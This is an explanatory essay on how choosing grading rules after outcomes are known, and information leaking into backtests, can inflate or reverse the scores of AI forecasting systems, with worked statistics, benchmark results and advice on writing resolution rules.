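# Choosing grading rules before outcomes when evaluating AI forecasting systems

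## What has to be settled before a forecasting system is graded

An AI forecasting system is a program that takes a question about the future and returns a probability. Most current ones run on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude. If a user asks whether the US Federal Reserve will cut interest rates at its next meeting, for example, the system searches the news, reasons about what it finds and returns a probability such as 0.2.

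No single outcome can show that a forecast of 0.2 was wrong, because events with that probability happen about one time in five. Evaluators therefore collect forecasts on many questions, wait for the outcomes, and combine the results into one score, which they compare with another forecaster's. The grading rules cover all the steps that turn forecasts and outcomes into the reported result, from defining the event to running the statistical test. People can choose these rules before or after they know the outcomes.

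Much of the public evidence on how good these systems are comes from two benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). It takes some questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts on events, and others from databases of prices, conflicts and economic statistics. New questions come out every two weeks, and a public leaderboard ranks the systems alongside ordinary people and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, which combines a leaderboard of standard models with seasonal tournaments in which developers enter forecasting bots for prize money (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). Professional forecasters answer some of the same tournament questions, and Metaculus compares them as a team with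 a team of the best bots.

### From one question to a reported score

Suppose a system gave a probability of 0.7 for March 2026 when asked "Will US inflation exceed 3% in March?" To grade that answer, we have to decide which inflation figure the question means. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026), published on 10 April, reported that consumer prices had risen 3.3% over twelve months and 0.9% over the month, with energy up 10.9% in March alone. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was 2.6% over twelve months and 0.2% over the month, as Greenleaf Trust (2026) reported the same day.

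| Reading of "inflation in March" | Figure | Above 3%? |
|---|---|---|
| All items, twelve months | 3.3% | Yes |
| All items, one month | 0.9% | No |
| All items, one month at an annual rate | about 11% | Yes |
| Core, twelve months | 2.6% | No |
| Core, one month at an annual rate | about 2.4% | No |

All items and core are both defensible readings of "inflation" here, but few people would defend the plain monthly reading. Karger and colleagues, in a sample question almost identical to this one, take the word to mean core. Resolution means deciding the outcome of a question by a stated source and rule. The resolution source has to name the publisher, the series and the release that counts. The release matters because agencies revise their figures. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, give a carefully specified example: will the first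 estimate of UK growth in the second quarter of 2026 exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter, according to the Office for National Statistics release of 13 August? ForecastBench instead resolves its database questions to the latest available value. Either rule is workable, but they produce different outcomes when a revision moves the figure across the question's threshold.

The horizon is the time between a forecast and the date its outcome is read. Just before the April release, economists' median expectation for twelve-month inflation was already 3.4%, so answering "yes" then took little skill. The same question was much harder for a forecaster who had only February's 2.4% to go on. Karger and colleagues ask for eight forecasts on each database question, at horizons from seven days to ten years, and a system may do well at some horizons and badly at others.

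The evaluator also has to set the threshold that turns a number into a yes-or-no event. The twelve-month all-items figure gives "yes" with a threshold of 3% and "no" with a threshold of 3.5%. An evaluator can avoid picking a round number by using a figure that is already public, but still has to choose which one. "Above last month's figure" (2.4%) gives "yes", while "above the median expectation" (3.4%) gives "no". A second threshold turns the system's probability into a yes-or-no forecast. The system's 0.7 counts as a "yes" if that threshold is 0.5 and as a "no" if it is 0.8.

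The usual score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ the forecast on question i and oᵢ its outcome. Suppose a system gives 0.9 to an event that happens, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that do not. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, and their mean, the Brier score, is 0.137. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe.

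Changing the score can reverse a ranking. The hit rate is the share of questions on which the forecast fell on the right side of 0.5. The system above has a hit rate of two out of three. A rival that answered 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 would have a perfect hit rate but a Brier score of 0.240, barely better than always answering 0.5. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, uses a forecaster of this type to warn against reading a rescaled Brier score as a percentage of correct answers.

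A score of 0.137 means little without a baseline, the reference forecast that the system has to beat. In the example, one event in three happened, so a forecaster who gave that base rate as the probability each time would have scored 0.222. Market prices are usually harder to beat. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) collected 150 open prediction-market questions in September 2026, and the initial market prices had a Brier score of 0.215 on the 144 questions they could score. A system that scored 0.23 on those questions would beat a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25, but lose to the market, and a report could truthfully lead with either result.

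The comparison also needs a test of whether the gap could be luck. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two sides were equally good. A two-sided test counts gaps in either direction, while a one-sided test counts only those in a direction named beforehand. If the test is symmetric and the gap falls in the named direction, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus analyses, reports that the professionals led the bots in FutureEval by 8.9 points a question in the last quarter of 2024, with p = 0.079. The interval reported with it shows that this p-value is two-sided, and it is above the conventional 0.05 limit for significance. A one-sided test for a lead by the professionals would give about 0.04 on the same data, which is significant.

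Exclusion rules determine which questions and forecasts count. Tao and colleagues left out markets priced below 10% or above 90% because little uncertainty remained in them. Rules for missing answers also vary. When a system skips a database question, ForecastBench fills in an uninformed 0.5. When it skips a market question, ForecastBench fills in the crowd's forecast, which Karger and colleagues concede some may find overly generous. Wang and colleagues instead score each run only on the questions it answered, and two of OpenAI's models declined some questions, mostly political ones. A system can gain under that rule by skipping hard questions.

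Finally, evaluators have to settle the stopping date. ForecastBench updates its scores nightly and grades forecasts on unresolved market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast. A submission appears on a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its database questions have resolved, typically after about ten days, and on the main leaderboard after 50 days. Rankings can change throughout, so if no date is fixed in advance, a developer can choose which night's ranking to quote.

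That makes eight choices: resolution source, horizon, threshold, score, baseline, comparison test, exclusions and stopping date. A specification is a set of options, one for each choice. Even two acceptable options per choice would allow 2⁸ = 256 specifications for the same set of forecasts.

### Live evaluations and backtests

In a live evaluation, the evaluator records the forecasts before the outcomes exist. In a backtest, the system answers questions that have already resolved, and the evaluator withholds later information as far as possible. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call live evaluation the gold standard, but explain that backtesting is appealing because it produces results immediately, while a live evaluation can take months or years.

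Later information gets into backtests in ways that are hard to prevent. The model may have learned of events after its official training cutoff. The choice of questions can also give answers away. Paleka and colleagues use the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A system that knows it is being graded in 2025 can work out that the answer is "no", because "yes" could not have been settled before 2026. Search is probably the largest source of leaks. Tao and colleagues saved what four commercial search services returned while their questions were open, then reran the same queries with date filters after the questions were settled. For up to 92% of the questions, the new results all but stated the outcome. Date filters miss some leaks because a web page can keep its original date while its content changes, as when a match preview becomes a report of the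 result.

Wang and colleagues tried to keep information from after the forecast date out of their own backtest. A language model that saw neither the question nor the answer judged whether each web page's text was public before that date, and it withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. This method makes backtests more credible, but no such filter can remove what a forecasting model learned in training.

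These precautions all concern what information the forecaster has, but the grader has to know the outcomes to compute a score. Suppose two systems answered the March question on 1 March, with time stamps to prove it. System A gave a probability of 0.7 and system B gave 0.3. On 10 April the evaluator reads both inflation figures and notices that the question did not specify which one to use. If all-items inflation counts, A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.49. If core inflation counts, the scores are reversed. The evaluation was live and neither system had access to anything it should not have, yet the evaluator's choice of figure decides which system wins. Evaluators have the same freedom whenever a rule is still open when the outcomes arrive, such as whether to annul an awkward question or which forecast horizon to use for the headline result.

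A backtest can guard against this better than a carelessly run live evaluation. For recurring statistics, Wang and colleagues compute each threshold by a fixed formula from values published before the forecast date, so the outcome cannot influence the threshold. They disclose, however, that outcomes were visible when some questions in their first release were written. An evaluation therefore needs two separate checks, one on what the system could have known when it forecast and one on what the evaluators knew when they set the rules.

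### Where AI forecasting stands

Choosing grading rules after outcomes are known would matter less if AI systems were far better or far worse than skilled human forecasters. Until recently, the AI systems were clearly worse. Earlier in 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues reported ForecastBench Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.103 for the best AI systems. They projected from the trend that AI systems would match superforecasters in May 2027.

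It came sooner. On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In a one-sided test of equal accuracy, the leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Failing to find a difference is weaker than showing equality, and the institute's wording, "likely reached parity", fits that. The superforecasters' accuracy is also extrapolated from forecasts made in 2024, an extrapolation that Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes.

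FutureEval shows the same convergence with professionals who answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals for every season in which Metaculus has compared them. A score of zero means equal performance, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team against professionals, points per question | p-value |
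|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 (two-sided) |

The summer gap is much smaller than the variation between questions. Individual rankings still favour the humans somewhat, since four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes further than Metaculus, saying that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, is more cautious. He thinks the systems are close to human performance but likens their recent tournament successes to exhibition matches.

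Evidence is mixed on whether AI systems can forecast better than prediction markets. All the language models that Tao and colleagues tested were less accurate than the market price. In the backtest by Wang and colleagues, the best three systems slightly outperformed the market on the 54 questions where a comparison was possible. The two studies used different questions, models and search tools, and the search tool alone can affect results considerably. In Tao and colleagues' study, changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst models.

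With margins this thin, the result can depend on which bots are counted. Wilson's figure of −0.26 is for a team of the ten best bots, while a team of all 274 bots in the same tournament scored −12.08. Metaculus picks the ten by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer, so the outcomes of the questions both groups answered do not affect the selection.

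## How much a score can rise when the rules are chosen afterwards

Suppose a system with no skill answers 100 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin. On average it gets half of them right, with a standard error (the typical distance between a result and its long-run average) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A one-sided test at the 5% level counts a hit rate as better than chance if it is more than 1.645 standard errors above 50%, which here means above 58.2%. If an evaluator fixes one specification beforehand, the coin-flipper passes about one time in twenty.

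Now suppose the evaluator leaves three rules open until the outcomes are in. There are three reasonable definitions of the outcome, four horizons and five thresholds, which makes 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 specifications. The evaluator works out the hit rate under each one and reports the best. If the 60 hit rates were independent of each other, the highest would lie on average 2.32 standard errors above 50%, at 61.6%. The chance that at least one of them passes the test is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. (Hits come in whole numbers, so passing really takes 59 of them, which a coin-flipper manages 4.4% of the time. That brings the 95% down to 93%.)

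An evaluator can get much of this effect without computing all 60 results. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) models a researcher who tries specifications one at a time, stops at the first significant result and publishes it. After each failure the researcher either publishes the null result, with probability q, or moves on to the next specification. With m independent specifications and a test at level α, the chance of publishing a false positive works out as

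α × (1 − sᵐ) / (1 − s), where s = (1 − α)(1 − q)

Suppose a researcher can try up to 60 specifications with a 5% test, and after each null result has a probability q of stopping and publishing it. If q = 0, the researcher publishes a null only after trying every specification, and gets a false positive 95% of the time, as above. The false positive rate falls to 34% if q = 0.1 and to 9.5% if q = 0.5. At q = 0.5, adding more specifications hardly changes the rate because the researcher rarely gets far enough to try them.

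### Why overlapping specifications gain less

Sixty specifications of one evaluation are not independent, because they grade the same system on much the same events. If a system guesses yes or no by flipping a coin, the correlation between its hits under two specifications is 2a − 1, where a is the share of questions that both specifications grade the same way. Two thresholds that give the same grade on 90% of questions have a correlation of 0.8. The correlation would be zero only if they disagreed on half the questions.

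The effect of this overlap is easy to derive if every pair of specifications has the same correlation ρ. Measure each specification's luck in standard errors and split it into two parts:

zᵢ = √ρ × c + √(1 − ρ) × eᵢ

Here c is luck common to all the specifications and eᵢ is luck peculiar to specification i. Each has mean 0 and variance 1. Choosing the best specification does nothing to c, which averages out to zero, so the whole gain comes from the eᵢ and shrinks by the factor √(1 − ρ). The standard error of a coin-flipper's hit rate on n questions is 50%/√n, which gives

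expected best hit rate = 50% + m* × √(1 − ρ) × 50%/√n

where m* is the average maximum of that many independent standard normal draws (2.32 for 60). At a correlation of 0.8 the factor is √0.2 = 0.447, and the expected best of 60 falls from 61.6% to 55.2%. The table shows the result for other numbers of specifications, up to the 256 that come from two options for each of eight choices.

| Specifications tried | Expected best hit rate, independent | Expected best hit rate, correlation 0.8 | Chance that one passes, independent | Chance that one passes, correlation 0.8 |
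|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 51.3% | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 53.4% | 40% | 15% |
| 60 | 61.6% | 55.2% | 95% | 25% |
| 256 | 64.1% | 56.3% | over 99.9% | 34% |

Even with heavy overlap, searching through 60 specifications raises the chance of a false positive to five times the test's nominal 5%. The first few alternatives add the most. If the specifications are independent, going from one to ten raises the expected best score by 7.7 points, while going from 60 to 256 adds only 2.5. The figures that assume equal correlations are only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because real correlations vary from pair to pair. Neighbouring thresholds, for example, overlap more than different definitions of the outcome do.

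The inflation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of questions grows. With 400 questions instead of 100, the expected best score among 60 specifications is 55.8% if the specifications are independent and 52.6% if they correlate at 0.8. With 10,000 questions, it is 51.2% and 50.5%. The chance that at least one specification passes the significance test does not change, because the pass mark moves closer to 50% at the same rate. Corrections for multiple tests can address this, but only if the evaluator honestly reports how many specifications they tried.

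The formula also assumes that luck on one question is independent of luck on the others. Paleka and colleagues give a counterexample in which a system in September 2024 has to forecast American political and economic events of 2025, many of which depend on the coming presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners, while a system that treats one winner as certain will do very well or very badly on the whole set. If hits on 100 questions have an average correlation of only 0.05 with each other, the standard error rises from 5 points to about 12, and every figure for the gain from choosing rules rises with it. Paleka and colleagues add that when a benchmark ranks many systems, the top one has probably had this kind of luck. This selection among systems comes on top of any selection among rules.

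The same reasoning applies to a gap between two Brier scores, with the standard error of the gap in place of 50%/√n. If the difference between two equally good forecasters' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, a made-up but plausible figure, the standard error of the gap on 100 questions is 0.02. An evaluator who knew in advance which forecaster to favour, and chose the best of 60 specifications correlated at 0.8, would then find that forecaster ahead by about 0.021 on average. That is more than the 0.017 by which superforecasters led the best AI systems in the ForecastBench scores from earlier in 2026.

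### The same methods under different rules

The gains described so far come entirely from luck. Changing a rule can also change what the evaluation measures, which shifts the result no matter how many questions there are. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, measured the size of this shift. They work for Field Nation, an online marketplace where businesses hire technicians, and they compared ways of forecasting the value of work completed each month. Their data cover 1,887 business customers over 67 months. The 24 methods and one textbook reference range from classical statistics to neural networks and large models pretrained on time series, but none is a language model. One of the 24 is the company's production baseline, which takes last year's figure for the same month and adjusts it for recent momentum.

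When Islam and Mohammed scored forecasts of the market total, this baseline came second of 19 methods, and none beat it significantly. For individual customers, it came 23rd of 25, and 19 methods beat it significantly. The two comparisons also differed in the list of methods, the starting dates and the error measure, so Islam and Mohammed reran both with the same 19 methods and the same eight starting dates. The baseline again came second on the total, and came 17th on individual customers. To check whether the reversal came from counting small customers as much as large ones, they also weighted customers by their volume of business, which moved the baseline only from 23rd to 20th.

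A simple method does well on the total because customers' ups and downs largely cancel when added together. In a typical month the total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer moves by 32%. Almost any method can follow the smooth seasonal total, but the methods differ on the irregular series that make it up. Ranked by its average placing among the 19 methods, the baseline was fifth on the total, fell to 12th as soon as Islam and Mohammed divided the customers into five groups, and was 17th with 625 groups.

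Luck cannot explain this, because when Islam and Mohammed redrew the set of customers at random 2,000 times, the baseline came 23rd in 1,992 of them. Someone who read only that the baseline was second of 19 would have a true and reproducible figure but would be badly misled about which method to use for individual customers.

The ranking of methods also depended on the choice of score. Companies often want both a single-number forecast and a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 95%. Islam and Mohammed ranked the methods once on their single numbers and once on their ranges. The rank correlation between the two orders, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.39 overall and 0.02 for customers with intermittent demand, who buy only now and then. The best method for single numbers ranked 11th for ranges. These correlations are rough because there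 were only 25 methods, but they were clearly higher for customers who bought regularly (0.61 for those with smooth demand).

By contrast, extending the horizon from six months to twelve barely changed the ranking. The two rankings correlated at 0.98, and no method moved more than three places. Not every open choice matters much for this panel, but it is hard to know which ones do before trying them. Islam and Mohammed designed two statistics to predict how strongly the unit of analysis would affect a ranking, but both failed their preregistered tests.

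Islam and Mohammed ran the same procedure on M5, a public dataset of sales in ten Walmart stores, to see whether the reversal was peculiar to one company. A baseline of the same type came first of seven methods on total sales and last on individual products in individual stores. On Australian tourism figures, which are smooth even at the finest level, the baseline also fell from first to last, but only one of its six rivals was significantly better. The reordering of methods between single-number forecasts and ranges did not recur on M5, where the correlation between the two was 0.89. Islam and Mohammed suspected that the more varied list of methods in their own panel explained the difference, but when they added five pretrained models to the M5 comparison, the correlation was again 0.89. They say they have not found the cause. Several datasets therefore support the result about the unit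 of analysis, while the near-zero correlation comes from one company's data.

They also report a mistake of their own. One of their scores divides a method's error by the error of a simple reference forecast. In a first run, they used the wrong version of the reference error for one competitor, the company's rule for choosing a method for each customer. This made the rule look much worse than doing nothing, with an apparently overwhelming test result, when it actually did considerably better. Nobody had chosen the denominator to get a result, so even an unintentional change in scoring can produce an effect this large.

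Rankings of language models can also reverse when the grading rules change. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable models made better forecasts by the Brier score but worse ones at a long horizon by CRPS, which grades a forecast of the whole distribution.

### One experiment with 2,430 specifications

With a language model, an evaluator can try many versions of an experiment in an afternoon. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, did this to show how much the results could vary. Her experiment was about anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. She used nine models, three system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives), three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions, and two rules for outliers (keep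 or drop them). Together, these choices give 2,430 specifications.

For each specification, she computed an anchoring index. A value of zero means the anchor had no effect, and a positive value means estimates moved towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' values ran from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could use the same experiment to show that language models anchor as people do, do not anchor, or move away from the anchor, depending on which specifications they reported.

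Vaccaro points out that a researcher could even present such a selection as a robustness check, by reporting that the effect held in three models from different families. There are 84 ways to pick three models out of nine. Readers will take the agreement as evidence that the finding is general, unless they know the researcher tested six others.

The experiment is limited evidence about forecasting because estimation questions with an anchor are not forecasts. Vaccaro calls it illustrative and draws no conclusion about whether models really anchor. Most of what she varied (the model, the prompt, the presentation) would belong to the forecasting system or to the questions, and only the outlier rule is purely a matter of grading. The full range from reverse anchoring to strong anchoring therefore overstates how much regrading a fixed set of forecasts could change the results.

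Vaccaro's argument about time and money applies better here. Experiments on people require recruitment, payment and ethical review, which discourages researchers from trying hundreds of versions. Another run with a language model takes seconds and costs pennies. Regrading takes even less time and money, since the forecasts already exist and a new threshold or exclusion rule takes one line of code. Vaccaro concludes that researchers should register their plans beforehand, and proposes a template for them.

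### The "superhuman" forecaster of 2024

A well-known early case in language-model forecasting shows how a small change in the rules can change a study's main claim. On 8 September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, announced FiveThirtyNine, a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the bot got 87.7% of 177 already resolved Metaculus questions right, give or take 1.4 points, against 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. The paper calls the bot superhuman on the ground that crowds of experienced forecasters are mostly superhuman themselves.

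A lead of 0.7 percentage points on 177 questions is a difference of about one question. The Brier scores in the accompanying technical report were less conclusive.

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine, unadjusted | 0.0999 |
| Metaculus crowd, unadjusted | 0.0952 |
| FiveThirtyNine, recalibrated | 0.0934 |

The unadjusted bot was behind the crowd by 0.0047. After recalibration it was ahead by 0.0018. The method, known as Platt scaling, starts from the log-odds of a forecast, ln(p / (1 − p)), multiplies them by one number and adds another:

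new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

With a = 1.5 and b = 0, for example, a forecast of 0.8 becomes 0.89, a forecast of 0.2 becomes 0.11, and a forecast of 0.5 stays at 0.5. This helps a forecaster whose probabilities are too close to 0.5. A value of a below 1 helps one who is too confident, and in both cases the forecaster has learned nothing new about the events.

Recalibrating only one of two forecasters can give it a lead even if they were identical to begin with. Suppose both say 0.8 about events that happen eight times out of nine. Each has an expected Brier score of 0.107. If an evaluator recalibrates one forecaster's predictions to 0.89, its expected score improves to 0.099. The resulting lead of 0.008 is more than four times the margin by which the recalibrated bot beat the crowd.

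In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if the human forecasts had gone through the same processing. Recalibration improved the bot's score by 0.0065. Any improvement above 0.0018, less than a third as much, would have put the crowd back ahead. FutureSearch builds forecasting systems and declares the conflict of interest, but this objection rests on published scores that anyone can compare.

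A developer may treat recalibration as part of the system, because users see only the final probability. The Metaculus crowd forecast is also adjusted, since it gives more weight to recent predictions. Comparing finished products is reasonable if the evaluator adopts that rule beforehand and fits the two numbers, a and b, on other questions. Comparing raw forecasts, or recalibrating both sides, is also reasonable. But with margins this small, these rules produce different winners, and readers have no reason to trust any of the results unless the evaluator chose the rule before the outcomes were known.

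The rule for selecting questions was also left open. *Is superhuman AI forecasting BS?*, a blog post from the same month, contrasts the 177 questions Phan and colleagues used with the 48,754 in an earlier paper they cited. The blogger found almost no detail in the four-page technical report on how they had picked the 177, and had to look for it in the comments under a prediction market.

The result did not hold on other questions. Danny Halawi, who led an earlier paper on forecasting with language models, ran the published code on 324 questions that had all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141. Scores from different question sets can't be compared directly, but the gap between bot and crowd can, and it had grown from almost nothing to 0.054 in the crowd's favour. Nobody seems to have repeated Halawi's test independently. Halawi also noticed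 that GPT-4o's training data included events from the end of October 2023, later than Phan and colleagues had assumed, and that one of these events was the subject of a Metaculus question. Some of the bot's apparent accuracy may therefore have come from answers the model had been trained on, and recalibrating the crowd would not have fixed that problem.

FutureSearch criticised a second paper from 2024, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* by Schoenegger and colleagues, for not preregistering its equivalence margin. The paper compared a group of language models with a human crowd on 31 questions and concluded that the two were equivalent. The margin is the largest difference in scores that still counts as equivalent, and Schoenegger and colleagues set it at 0.081 on the Brier scale. The human crowd scored 0.19, so a forecaster scoring as high as 0.271 would count as equivalent, including one who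 answers 0.5 to every question and scores 0.25. FutureSearch adds that a margin this wide is inconsistent with one of the paper's preregistered results.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could not statistically distinguish some AI systems from superforecasters. Those systems were much newer than the ones tested in 2024, so their results do not show whether the 2024 comparisons were sound.

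### Leaked answers are a separate problem

Leakage can also make a weak system look good, but it changes the forecasts, whereas choosing rules afterwards changes only the grade. Registering the rules in advance prevents that choice, but it doesn't stop a search engine from returning news published after the forecast date.

Researchers have measured leakage more thoroughly, and its effects can be very large. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one directly revealed the answer. A language model then forecast 93 of the questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages,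 and 0.108 with pages that had strong leaks. The researchers had picked these 93 questions because at least one page revealed the answer, so the average effect across a whole benchmark would be smaller. Even so, the gap of 0.134 is about twenty times the effect of recalibration on FiveThirtyNine.

Telling a model to ignore information from its training does not prevent that information from affecting its forecasts. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to forecast as if they had no information from after a given date. On 477 questions, a 52% gap in performance remained between models told to ignore later information and models that lacked it. Models trained for extended reasoning were worse at simulating ignorance, although their written reasoning looked better.

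A small leak also improves a score disproportionately. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as moving a forecast part of the way towards the true outcome. Suppose the forecast without the leak would be 0.6 and the event happens. The error is 0.4 and the Brier score is 0.16. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to 1, it becomes 0.8 and the score drops to 0.04. Because the score squares the error, moving the forecast halfway gives three quarters of the improvement that full knowledge would give.

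They also prove that nobody can work out the amount of leakage from a backtest's scores alone. A model may do better on older questions because it remembers the answers, or because its training data covers that period well and gives it legitimate background knowledge. Both explanations can produce the same scores. If a model averages 0.10 on questions from before its training cutoff, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.10 to 1, and more questions of the same kind would not narrow the range.

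The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of it on five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that had resolved after each model's documented cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by up to 0.061, and would have failed the check. Zhang and Stadie therefore look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or compare the model with another that cannot have seen the answers. With these methods, they found no significant leakage at the boundaries they tested in five models that had looked suspicious on the simple comparison.

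A fresh live test under the same rules can expose both leakage and lucky specifications. The coin-flipper with a hit rate of 61.6% under its best specification would average 50% on 100 new questions, and a system that had relied on leaked answers would no longer have them. Halawi's replication used different questions, but they had already resolved, so it was not a live test. It cast doubt on the 2024 claim without showing how much of the original score came from leaks, one-sided recalibration or chance. Even a live test would not expose a rule that favours one side for a lasting reason. If someone picks the market total because the baseline looks good on it, the baseline will very probably look good on next year's total too. Measuring how much that choice mattered requires a comparison with the other defensible rules.

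No study appears to have measured how much rule selection has inflated scores across language-model forecasting benchmarks. Paleka and colleagues, who documented many faults in published evaluations, say they have no proof that correcting them would lower the claimed performance. Anyone with stored forecasts and outcomes could easily regrade them under every defensible specification and publish the spread, which would show how much an evaluator could have gained by choosing among specifications. Measuring how much evaluators actually gained would also require a dated record of when they settled each rule, which most published evaluations lack.

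## Writing the resolution rule

An evaluator should write the resolution rule before anyone forecasts, in enough detail that two people working separately would record the same outcome. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two forecasters read the criteria carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own.

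"Will US inflation exceed 3% in March?" allows exactly that, since the all-items figure (3.3%) gives "yes" and the core figure (2.6%) gives "no". A repaired version would be: "Will the US Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers have risen by more than 3.0% over the twelve months to March 2026?" It needs a rule like this one:

| Part of the rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Quantity | All items, US city average |
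| Unit and transformation | Percentage change from March 2025 to March 2026, not seasonally adjusted |
| Source | Bureau of Labor Statistics news release for March 2026 |
| Version | The figure in the first release, whatever the Bureau publishes later |
| Reading time | 8:30 a.m. Eastern Time (12:30 UTC) on 10 April 2026, or on publication if the release is late |
| Rounding | One decimal place, as published; exactly 3.0% counts as "no" |
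| Missing source | If the Bureau has published no figure by 23:59 UTC on 31 May 2026, the evaluator annuls the question |
| Who decides | Two resolvers who have seen no forecasts; a third settles disagreements |
| Other grounds for annulment | None |

Details such as the time zone and rounding can change how a question resolves. An event at 9 p.m. in New York on 31 December falls on 1 January in UTC, which Metaculus uses when a question gives no time zone. If the unrounded unemployment rate were 4.34%, it would exceed a threshold of 4.3%, but the published figure of 4.3% would not.

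For official statistics, an evaluator can fix all the definitions once and reuse them every month. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for LiveMacroEval, a live benchmark in which language models estimate sixteen US indicators before their official release. Every model receives the same title, unit and transformation for each indicator, including whether it is a headline or core figure. The word "inflation" alone would not specify these details, which differ between price indicators. Consumer prices are measured as the twelve-month change in the all-items index, producer prices as a one-month change without seasonal adjustment, and the price index for personal consumption as a one-month change with seasonal adjustment.

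### When the figure changes or never appears

Agencies revise many of their figures, so the rule has to specify which version counts. LiveMacroEval grades GDP forecasts against the advance estimate, which comes out about a month after the quarter ends. Using the first release gives a quick answer that later revisions don't change. Using the latest figure may bring the outcome closer to the truth, but the rule then has to set the date on which the figure is read, so that the evaluator can't choose among versions. Metaculus allows a question to use both, resolving on initial results and re-resolving if the final results differ, as might happen with an election.

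Revisions further complicate growth rates because they also change the base. Suppose an agency reports retail sales of 100.0 for January, then a month later reports 100.4 for February and revises January to 100.3. Sales grew by 0.4% from the old January figure but by only 0.1% from the new one. The simplest solution is to use the percentage printed in the release.

The evaluator should also save a copy of the source on the day. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer hold the original values, so someone using them to resolve an old question would get the wrong figure for the first release.

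A source may also never be published. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect its October 2025 survey data on consumer prices because of the government shutdown. It cancelled that month's report, and its November release left out one-month changes wherever October data were missing. But November price levels were available, so a question about the twelve-month change could still resolve even where one about the one-month change could not.

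The Bureau said it could not give users specific guidance on the gap. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach* (2025), the bank generated its own monthly rates for October to keep its forecasting model running. That is reasonable for a model, but an evaluator who picks a substitute after seeing the forecasts can also choose which forecast wins. Bond issuers had prepared better, and Bloomberg's *Traders in $7 Trillion Market Turn to Obscure Option to CPI Data* (2025) describes investors studying fallback clauses that lawyers had written into inflation-linked contracts decades earlier.

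Without such a clause, the platform's default applies. Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, a question is about the "true answer" unless its writer specifies that it is about what a particular source will publish. For true-answer questions, administrators may replace a source they consider defunct, obsolete or inadequate with an equivalent. An evaluator who wants to prevent such a replacement has to say so in the question.

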